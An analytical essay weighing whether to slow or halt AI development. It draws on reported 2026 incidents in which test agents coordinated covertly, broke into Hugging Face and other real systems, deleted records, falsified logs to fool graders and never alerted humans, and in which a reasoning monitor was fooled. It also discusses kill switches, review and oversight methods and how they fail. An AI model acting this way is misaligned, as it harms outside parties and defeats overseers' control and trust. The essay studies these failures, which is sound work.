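In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software by starting tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, later spent six days at the company investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into its internal systems and private records.

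No human had told the agents to do this. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The makers of the test included such tasks unintentionally, and estimate that they make up 30 to 40 per cent of it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from this group. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and most of those that joined the attack wanted information about how the automatic marking worked. The attack was unnecessary, because they already had answers that would have passed and were trying to get round a further check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

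Agents of this kind write out their reasoning as they work, which gives investigators some idea of why they acted. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few wrote that it might be unethical, but this seldom changed what they did next. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data, which it considered manipulation. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found at most six in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none in which it did so. In at least 96, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. These falsifications were small trials intended to fool the marking program, and the agents rarely wrote about deceiving people.

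The attack on Hugging Face ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but do not know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI began stopping the test runs only after a security alert on 19 July. It then locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed the training of others. In late May one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise what was happening.

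In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during similar tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and it could reach the real internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real firm with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records.

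Nobody stopped these agents while they were running. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, but missed the fourth, from January, until August. One model stopped on its own after concluding that the systems it was attacking were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

Anthropic first thought the models had acted this way because they believed they were in a simulation, since they kept writing that they were. It later regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue and was reckless in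 pursuing its task. The company found no sign that any of the models had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

### Which claim do the incidents support?

None of the incidents was a full loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda for safety research, reserves that term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control, and Anthropic's runs ended after ten to 34 hours of work. But people failed to direct these systems throughout the incidents, and in several cases they did not know it.

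The incidents are good evidence that known methods of control are not keeping up. Agents organised an attack involving hundreds of participants in a few days, while the warning signs went unrecognised for weeks. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated, also struggled to keep up. Most of the records were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack on a small scale, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI itself concluded that it needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

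It is harder to say whether the incidents show that no known method works, though some methods did fail. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect anything so serious, and its researchers could not find a single root cause in the training. They also tried out a new program that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had made a persuasive case that everything was simulated.

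Other methods would probably have worked if they had been in use. Both companies had deliberately turned off or reduced some of their safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this sort of behaviour, and it believes that properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Such isolation would not help in every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it also took unauthorised actions.

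Training seems to make some difference too. In a simulated copy of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A model that attacks strangers in three tests out of ten is still hardly under control. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement, because the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Still, if the fall is real, it is some evidence that developers can reduce such behaviour.

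None of this supports the claim that no method of control could ever work, but the way these incidents ended doesn't show that people could stop a superintelligence either. The agents made little effort to hide from humans, got in one another's way and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. A far more capable system that was just as reckless might make none of those mistakes.

### What do AI researchers believe?

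The research group AI Impacts regularly asks people who publish at the main AI conferences what they expect. Its newest survey dates from 2024, and the results came out in 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 1,580 researchers took part, most of them academics with no ties to a company. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

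Concern seems to have grown a little. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the previous survey, of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5 per cent on most versions of the question and 10 per cent on the one that asked specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher now.

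These figures are alarming, given that the respondents are helping to develop the technology, but they do not show that researchers believe AI is uncontrollable. Someone who was sure that no control method could ever work, and who expected companies to build superintelligence anyway, should give an answer close to 100 per cent. A researcher might answer 10 per cent because they think control is difficult but will probably succeed, or because they see a one-in-ten chance that it is impossible, and the survey results do not show which. The large majority in favour of more safety research suggests that most researchers think such work can achieve something. Knowing how to build AI does not make a person good at forecasting the end of humanity, so the survey is better evidence of researchers' level of concern than of the actual risk.

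### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy complains that researchers have worked for years on controlling AI without first showing that the problem can be solved. He looked for a proof or rigorous argument that it can and found only opinions. The complaint is fair, but he found no proof that the problem is unsolvable either. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "impossible" can mean either that somebody has proved from stated assumptions that a thing cannot be done, or simply "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky added that he had always used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first sense, but his argument and the containment theorem establish at most that nobody can guarantee perfect safety.

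Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, thinks it matters rather little that nobody can yet see a way to control advanced AI. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says that clearly stated problems about algorithms are usually solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is. Yet Alexander quotes him as putting the chance of doom at "50/50" shortly after AI reaches human level. The two views are compatible because, even if control is possible, a disaster only requires companies to build a superintelligence before anyone has worked out how to control it.

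His observation helps less if the problem is not clearly stated. Researchers have to find out what a trained model will do in situations that nobody has tested, and Anthropic's experience suggests how easily they can miss something. Christiano expects that a messier problem would break down into a long list of fairly easy tasks. He may be right, but people would have to finish those tasks before they needed the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends estimating how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed. Good estimates would help both sides more than further argument about whether perfect safety is possible.

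There is strong evidence that control of today's agents is falling behind, and no one can show that any known method would control a superintelligence. If developers have to show that a system is controllable before they build it, this already counts against building a superintelligence now. But the evidence does not establish the strongest version of the premise, that no method could ever work, so it leaves open whether researchers would find one during a slowdown.

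## Is the problem that AI moves too fast, or that humans cannot understand it at any speed?

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that human control is falling behind AI. People who favour a slowdown reply that if AI is developing faster than anyone can learn to control it, the obvious remedy is to develop it more slowly, just as a driver who cannot read the road signs at 150 kilometres an hour can slow down without stopping.

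Amodei made this case in September 2026. He wrote that since about the summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly due to its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Because he feared that this self-improvement could outrun human control, he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and added that progress would still seem fast. Pacing, as he described it, means that companies take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training.

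He drew the same lesson from the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a group of more capable but similarly misaligned agents could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He fears that capability will grow while alignment stays roughly where it is.

To see what "keeping up" would take, suppose that AI now scores 100 points on some scale of ability, that people can control AI up to 110 points, and that safety research raises this limit by 5 points a year. If AI gains 20 points a year, it passes the limit after eight months. At 10 points a year it does so after two years, and at 5 or fewer it never does. A mild slowdown therefore only postpones the loss of control, which is what advocates of a shutdown say every slowdown does, but a severe enough one prevents it.

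The reply fails if safety research has a limit. If no amount of work could raise the controllable level above 150 points, an AI that gained one point a year would still reach that level in fifty years.

The case for slowing AI rather than pausing it is also weaker if control is already behind. Suppose AI stands at 100 points, people can control it only up to 90, and safety research raises that limit by 5 points a year. Slowing AI to 5 points a year would keep the gap at 10 points. Slowing it to 3 points a year would close the gap in five years, and stopping it would close the gap in two. Someone who accepts Amodei's reasoning, but thinks the incidents show that control is already behind, has a reason to prefer a pause until the gap closes.

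Amodei does not treat speed as the whole problem. He wrote that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and "if at all" leaves open the possibility that companies should not pursue it at any speed. He may have meant only ordinary caution. Taken literally, though, his words would allow a ban on self-improvement while other AI development continued more slowly.

### How fast AI develops and how fast it acts

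People who complain about the speed of AI may mean how fast companies develop new systems or how fast a finished system acts. Slowing development changes only the first. If OpenAI had taken three more years to build the models that attacked Hugging Face, the agents could still have organised themselves within days. The extra years would have helped only if somebody had used them to prepare for agents that work that fast.

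In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that because humans are slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". A car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it. This can happen even if the machine is no smarter than the driver.

He argued that people need to know when they should stop a machine, as well as be able to stop it. He compared people who lack that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work well but who cannot stand up because their bodies do not tell them what position they are in. The owner of a bottle factory that runs automatically at full output can halt it whenever he likes, but he may still go bankrupt if he realizes six months too late that he should have.

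Wiener also considered the speed of science, but in 1960 he thought the problem was that it moved slowly. He wrote that fifty years of scientific development are like a day in the life of a person, so an individual scientist sees only a small part of what the work leads to. Recursive self-improvement would create the opposite problem. If AI does the research, the speed at which AI acts becomes the speed at which AI develops, and both may be too fast for people to follow. This is the only case where slowing development also means slowing some finished systems. For example, a company could run fewer research agents, or make them wait for human approval before training a new model.

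### What a five-second pause can do

When a machine acts too fast for people to interrupt, another machine can sometimes interrupt it. Financial markets have had to rely on this for years. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that September.

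The economist Donald Marron quoted its summary at length in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). At 2.32 p.m., in an already nervous market, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm used a program that was set to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the target for the next would be about 900.

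High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first of these contracts and soon wanted to sell them. Between 2.41 and 2.44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while selling about 2,000 to reduce their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though buyers who would hold the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The program finished in 20 minutes. The same firm had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

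Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on behalf of the exchange that the price of the E-Mini dropped sharply in about half a second just after 2.45. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. No human supervisor could have noticed the drop, worked out what it meant and halted the market that quickly. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The regulators' staff thought the pause had helped the recovery, though the order of events does not prove that it caused it. They concluded that a pause can give people time to rethink and trading programs time to reset. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) cited this finding in its discussion of further safeguards.

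Nobody needed to understand the crash to interrupt it. The pause depended only on a simple rule about prices that the exchange had written in advance. The joint report on the crash took almost five months and still left the story incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader with manipulating the market on the day of the crash, and the CFTC held him partly responsible for the conditions behind it.

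Such a rule protects only the trading it covers. The five-second pause applied to the E-Mini, and during the same crash some shares in well-known companies sold for a cent. The SEC later approved five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price stays outside a set range for 15 seconds. *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a trade-press report from FOW, reports that the regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if big news broke.

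In August 2012, Knight Capital launched new trading software that conflicted with older code. The firm sent out a flood of mistaken orders and lost about $440 million. Pauses stopped trading in only five of the nearly 150 affected shares, and humans reportedly took about 40 minutes to intervene.

The CFTC observed that fast trading had forced firms to hand much of their risk control to automatic systems that act equally fast. People now step in mostly beforehand, when they design and test the systems, or afterwards, when something fails. One safeguard the CFTC considered was a "kill switch" that cancels all of a firm's orders and blocks new ones until authorised people let trading resume.

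AI companies can use similar rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to have no internet access, so a program that stopped every agent as soon as one of them reached an outside computer might have ended the attack at its first step, without having to work out why the agent was there. But many agents need the internet to do their jobs, and a harmful action may look much like the thousands of permitted ones. There is no equivalent of a share price for a monitor to watch. A capable AI might also learn what level of activity triggers a pause and stay below it, which a trading program that looks only at volume does not try to do.

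A pause also has to come before the damage is permanent. Traders could buy back shares after the flash crash, and exchanges can cancel mistaken trades, but nobody can recall private records once they have spread across the internet. Wiener thought that if a machine acts too fast to interrupt and its actions can't be undone, people had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. For AI, that means solving alignment before the machine starts.

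The CFTC noted that trading firms had a reason to cut back their checks, because every check takes time, and that this could lead to "a competitive race to the bottom". A company that delays its AI agents while a monitor examines each action has the same reason to cut back if its rivals don't delay theirs. A slowdown that bound every company might reduce that pressure and make automatic stops more likely, even though it would not make any agent act more slowly.

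### Checking every change and recognising a harmful one

Automatic stops deal with dangers that somebody has described in advance. For other dangers, people have to look at what an AI system has done and judge it. They can fail because they do not look at everything or because they do not recognise what they see, and a slowdown affects these two failures very differently.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 changes a day to a company's software, and the company's reviewers have time to check 200. Ten of the 1,000 are harmful, spread evenly among the others. If the reviewers recognise every harmful change they check, they catch two a day and miss eight. If the company slows the system to 200 changes a day, the reviewers can check them all, and nothing harmful gets through.

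If the reviewers recognise only one harmful change in ten, the same slowdown helps much less, because the other nine still pass even though the reviewers now look at every change.

| Changes a day | Share checked | Harmful changes recognised when checked | Harmful changes caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | All | 20% |
| 200 | 100% | All | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1 in 10 | 2% |
| 200 | 100% | 1 in 10 | 10% |

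The share of harmful changes that reviewers catch is the share they check multiplied by the share of those they recognise as harmful. A slowdown can raise the share checked to 100 per cent. After that, extra time per change helps only if it makes the reviewers better at recognising harm.

Slowing the system down can help when reviewers miss things because they are tired or hurried, since a second look gives them another chance. If each look independently catches one harmful change in ten, two looks catch 19 per cent, and 22 looks catch about 90 per cent. Giving every change 22 looks with the same staff would work, but it would mean cutting the system's output from 1,000 changes a day to about nine.

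If reviewers miss things because they do not understand them, repeated reviews are no longer independent chances to catch them. A person who cannot read Chinese will not find the threat in a Chinese letter by reading it 22 times, but they could find it after spending some years learning Chinese, and a slowdown might give them those years. Extra time can go into repeated reviews or into research that teaches people what to look for, and only the research helps when the harm is hard to understand.

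Even when recognition stays poor, the slowdown cuts the number of harmful changes that get through from almost ten a day to fewer than two, because the system makes fewer changes of every kind. This helps if the damage soon becomes visible and engineers can repair it, since they have fewer repairs to make at a time. But if the damage stays hidden and builds up, the company still reaches the same state, only it takes five times as many days.

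Both problems appeared in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's investigators left much of their reading to AI agents, but could have done more of it themselves with more time or more people. Anthropic's experimental monitor examined Mythos 5's reasoning and still missed the problem. More time would probably not have helped that monitor, though it might have let researchers build a better one.

A slowdown can restore control if overseers need more time to review the system's work, or if research can catch up, but not if they couldn't understand the system's reasoning however long they had.

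### Is anything beyond understanding for ever?

Wiener thought people could probably, in principle, understand any machine they built "sooner or later", but he saw no reason to expect that they would do so before it had finished its task, or even within "any given number of years or generations". He thought human understanding would have to keep pace with what machines can do to prevent disasters. Amodei made much the same demand 66 years later when he called for risk prevention to keep up.

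Wiener's view is more hopeful than the claim that no method of control could ever work, but it may not do much to strengthen the case for a slowdown. If people needed fifty years to understand each new generation of AI, waiting until they did would effectively be a shutdown for anyone alive today. AI that moves too fast for us to understand is clearly different in principle from AI we could never understand, but the longer understanding takes, the closer a sufficient slowdown comes to a halt.

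People can often check a result without understanding how somebody reached it. Many people who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Wiener described checkers (draughts) programs that learned from experience and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer could not foresee the program's moves, and Wiener thought the programmer no longer had "completely effective control" of it. But the programmer could still see whether a move was legal and who had won.

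Whether this helps with advanced AI depends on the task. A sudoku has a few rules, and a solution that satisfies them is correct. Nobody has a similar list of rules for judging whether a new drug, an economic policy or a redesigned AI model will do harm ten years from now. An overseer who cannot follow the reasoning behind such a proposal has to wait for the consequences or trust the system that made it.

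Reviewers could also approve only the changes they understand. If a system's reasoning went beyond them, they would reject more and more of its work, and development would slow down by itself. If they stopped understanding anything new, development would stop. Under this rule, people lose some of the benefits of AI when they reach the limits of their understanding, but they keep control. The slowdown turns into a capability ceiling that nobody has to set in advance.

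The rule works only if people can tell when they do not understand. Reviewers who miss nine out of ten harmful changes may believe they understand all ten. A confusing proposal is relatively safe because it makes reviewers stop and ask questions, but they have little reason to question one that seems clear and has a flaw they cannot see. A system better than the reviewers at constructing arguments could produce such proposals without intending to deceive, if its training had rewarded it for work that reviewers approve. A careful company would also find the rule hard to keep while competitors accepted the work it rejected.

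### Can AI help people to understand AI?

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that tools could extend overseers' understanding beyond their unaided abilities. A microscope lets a biologist see things that no amount of patient looking would reveal without one. Software, including AI itself, might do the same for people who examine AI. A weaker model that developers have used for a long time and have good reason to trust could read a stronger model's work, point out suspicious steps and explain them in simpler terms. Experiments suggest that AI assistance can help people find faults they would otherwise miss, though the assistance is sometimes wrong.

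In the example of the 200 daily changes, a tool that helped reviewers recognize eight in ten harmful changes instead of one in ten would achieve about as much as independently reviewing every change 15 times, without slowing the system any further. A slowdown would give people time to build and test such a tool before they needed it, and a good tool would let development go somewhat faster without losing safety.

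Such help may not be reliable when it matters most. Developers may trust a weaker model because it is too limited to do much harm, but the same limits may prevent it from understanding a stronger one. A more capable assistant would understand more, but it would also need checking. Investigators at OpenAI faced a small version of this problem because the model they used to read the records had taken part in the attack. Automatic stops in financial markets avoid the problem because they aren't intelligent and follow a rule that a person can read and fully understand.

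One proposed way around the problem is a chain in which people check a weak model, that model checks a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the most capable. But mistakes can build up. If each of five links works 90 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, the whole chain works only 59 per cent of the time. Several different monitors examining the same system do better, because a harmful action has to get past all of them. That advantage shrinks if the monitors learned from similar data and so miss the same things.

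Developers can partly test whether the problem is speed or understanding. They can plant harmful changes among ordinary ones, count how many reviewers find, and then repeat the test with more time or with better tools. If reviewers find more when given more time, a slowdown is likely to help. If they improve only with better tools, the company needs those more than it needs delay. However, people can plant only the kinds of harm that they, or the AI helping them, already know how to produce, so a high detection rate would be weak evidence that reviewers could catch harm devised by a much more capable system.

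## Does extra time reduce the risk or only postpone it?

A slowdown gives people more years before AI reaches the critical threshold. Whether those years prevent a catastrophe or only postpone it depends on what happens to the risk in the meantime. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For instance, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2040 than by 2030. A step risk comes from making a transition, and people face it once, as parachutists do when they jump. Waiting in the plane for another ten minutes doesn't in itself make the jump safer, but checking the parachute during that time might.

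Under the argument for a shutdown, superintelligence is a step risk, meaning one that comes from crossing a threshold, and no preparation can lower it. If humans cannot control AI above the threshold, and nothing they learn beforehand changes that, crossing it in twenty years would be as deadly as crossing it today. Most supporters of a slowdown also think of superintelligence as a step risk, but they believe that people can lower the risk by preparing first.

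Waiting carries state risks, such as nuclear war, pandemics and the misuse of AI that already exists. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. If he was right, waiting adds comparatively little risk, and even slow progress on safety can justify it.

### Three ways the risk could change

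Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. This figure and the others in the table are invented to show how much depends on the effect of research.

| Delay | Fixed risk | Falling risk | Risk with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 10 years | 50% | 12.5% | 35% |
| 20 years | 50% | 3.1% | 31.3% |

If the risk is fixed, research does not reduce it, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent whenever the transition comes. If the risk is falling, research halves the chance of catastrophe every five years. If the risk has a floor of 30 per cent, research halves only the part above the floor. That part falls from 20 percentage points to 10 after five years and to 5 after ten, so the total risk after ten years is 35 per cent, and it never drops below 30 per cent however long the delay.

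If extra time doesn't reduce the risk, people who find a 50 per cent risk unacceptable now will find it just as unacceptable in ten years, so they should want a permanent ban. A risk that stays fixed fits the belief that no method of control could ever work, although someone sure of that would put the risk much closer to 100 per cent.

People may expect the risk to fall with time if they believe that no known method of control works yet, or that known methods cannot keep up at the present pace. That view supports a slowdown or a pause, and its length depends on how much risk people will accept. Cutting the risk from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would take about 28 years, and cutting it to one in a million would take about 95. Supporters of a slowdown who will accept very little risk may therefore have to ask for a delay longer than many shutdowns would last.

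A risk that falls but never drops below a minimum fits Yampolskiy's view that research can make AI safer but never safe. Half of the possible reduction in risk comes in the first five years and three quarters in the first ten. After that, delay gains very little, and people have to decide whether they would ever accept the remaining risk of about 30 per cent. If not, they should favour a permanent limit on AI capabilities, however well the research is going.

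While a risk is still falling, it is hard to tell whether it will keep falling or level off above zero. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, for example, newer models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5. That drop is good evidence against a fixed risk of misbehaviour in today's models, but it doesn't show whether the next improvement will be as large. Researchers also tend to solve the easier problems first, so early success may make it hard to see that the risk will level off.

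The table also assumes that people use the delay for research. If companies spent a ten-year delay mainly improving their products, the risk could stay at 50 per cent even though a solution existed.

### What are the years themselves worth?

Even a delay that does nothing for safety lets people live longer before they face the danger. If eight billion people live ten more years, that is 80 billion years of life, ignoring births and ordinary deaths. If superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, building it today would put all of those years at risk.

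Delaying superintelligence could also mean that more people die. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to some 620 million in ten years. A superintelligence that turned out well might have saved many of them by curing diseases and slowing ageing.

If waiting does not reduce the risk, the value of the extra years people live is an awkward reason for a temporary delay, because it applies equally when the delay ends. If it justifies waiting ten years, it will justify waiting another ten after that. So if people have the choice, they should build superintelligence at once or never. A slowdown that ends in superintelligence then makes sense only to someone who thinks that nobody can prevent superintelligence and that later is better than sooner.

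Other dangers could also destroy humanity during a delay. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that war, disease and everything else carry a combined 0.2 per cent chance of doing so each year, or about 2 per cent over ten years. A ten-year delay would then lower humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the transition from 50 to 49 per cent under a fixed AI risk, but raise it to almost 86 per cent under a falling one.

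Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the safety gained by waiting against the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. The best time to deploy is when safety work improves the odds of survival only as fast as those other dangers reduce them. If the risk from AI falls over time and the other dangers add 0.2 per cent a year, that point comes after about 26 years, when the risk from AI is down to 1.4 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and worried that selfish developers would accept a much higher one.

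### What could researchers do with the time?

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023 but could achieve a great deal now. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI was, he writes, like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used that time to work on alignment.

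This is a claim that the risk is falling fast. If research halved the risk every five years, two extra years would bring it from 50 per cent to about 38, a useful but modest reduction. If research halved it every year, two years would bring it to 12.5 per cent. Amodei gives reasons to think research has become much more productive, but he doesn't estimate how fast it lowers the risk.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, also argued that alignment research needs capable models to study. Before the release of GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory and small experiments. In her view, this did very little to show how to align powerful AI. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has said that its own efforts failed. Progress came when researchers could train large language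 models on human feedback, which made the models helpful and mostly harmless. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, with plausible but false ideas becoming accepted because nobody could test them.

If Belrose is right, a halt could stop the risk from falling any further. But her argument was stronger against a pause in 2023 than it is against one today. A halt now would leave researchers with models that can organise attacks, falsify records and find reasons to disregard a warning, and nobody has come close to explaining everything those models do. Her argument works against a halt at any level of capability only if researchers would soon run out of things to learn from existing models. She also put the chance of extinction through a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 per cent, which leaves much less risk for a pause to reduce.

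Grace argued for slowing down AI in 2022. She thought that even huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, but that this could still be worth it. Safety research and policy work would continue during that time. Relations between countries change often, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when people realised how serious Covid-19 was. An extra year gives the world eight billion person-years to improve matters, and people need to use only a tiny fraction of that time well. A one-year delay might also lead the public to allow several more.

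Grace complained that people in her field tend to treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all. Her complaint applies to the claim that a slowdown "only postpones" the disaster. Almost all safety measures, from vaccination to fire doors, postpone deaths that will come eventually, and a postponement can be long enough for circumstances to change.

She did take seriously the reasoning behind what Alexander later called the Surgical Pause, that developers who can delay only for a limited time should save the delay for later, though she thought it could go either way. Amodei's position in 2026 amounts to saying that the time to use that delay has come.

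Advocates of a shutdown reply that current models don't help with the hard part of alignment. They think training on human feedback teaches a model to play a pleasant character, without giving it aims that would stay safe if it became far more capable. They argue that a superintelligence would understand what people want very well and could still act against it, so understanding was never the difficulty. They also argue that the failure of MIRI's theoretical work doesn't show that the experimental work that replaced it is on the right track, since both could fail. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, MIRI's failure is roughly what we should expect.

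Grace quotes Yudkowsky as saying that researchers have to solve alignment within a time limit and get it right on the first critical attempt. He thought either difficulty alone would seriously threaten humanity. Restraint by the leading companies, he wrote, "just delays this time limit – it does not lift it", unless progress in computer hardware and software stops worldwide. More time would therefore help only with the first difficulty, and a slowdown would provide less time than a halt.

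Part of this disagreement can be tested. Researchers can develop a control method on weak models, leave it unchanged, and see how well it works on each stronger generation. If it keeps working, Amodei's claim becomes more plausible, but if it works worse each time, results from today's models are a poor guide to superintelligence. Neither result would be conclusive, because nobody can safely test the method on a system that could defeat its overseers.

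### Can safety work make the disaster worse?

So far, both sides have assumed that safety research does some good or, at worst, none. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, set out an argument that it may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall eventually. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from much higher would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

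Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen at some point. They count an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make it likely that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

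It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion few people can believe. They consider three kinds of reply.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. They also argue that near-perfect safety needs great precision, like hitting a tiny spot on a dartboard, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Even if AI helped to make AI safer, the balance between safety and danger would fluctuate, and with very powerful systems a brief lapse could be disastrous.

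These obstacles are real, but they do not make failure certain. Suppose the chance of failure is 10 per cent in the first year, and research halves the yearly chance every five years. The chance never reaches zero, yet the probability that failure ever happens is only about 55 per cent, because the later years add little. Failure becomes certain only if the yearly chance stops falling or falls too slowly.

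A second reply is that we could limit the damage from a disaster, as a net would for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it, and that nobody can bring back the dead. They accept that some measures both help prevent a disaster and limit its damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be worth having even though the chalk is not. Isolating AI systems from the internet might work in the same way, since it can prevent an attack and also limit how far one spreads.

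The remaining replies concern what happens after the first failure. People might learn from it, or AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe. Another reply is an analogy with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If the police can save only the village, of course they should, even though the first explosion will then be the larger one in the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but admit that the matter becomes complicated if a final AI catastrophe is coming anyway. They add that safety work might bring the catastrophe sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more money. As for learning, they argue that if safety measures make each failure worse, starting again after each one doesn't help.

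The effect of a slowdown depends on whether AI has some chance of failing each year or fails once it reaches a certain level of capability. Suppose the chance of a failure is 10 per cent every year, so that the first one comes after ten years on average. If AI gains 20 points of capability a year, it will have gained about 200 points by then. If it gains only 5 points a year, it will have gained about 50, and the first failure will be milder. But if researchers use the slowdown to cut the yearly chance to 2.5 per cent, the first failure comes after 40 years on average, when AI has again gained about 200 points. People have had thirty more years, but the failure is as severe as it would have been without the slowdown. If failure instead comes at a fixed level of capability, a slowdown delays it without making it less severe.

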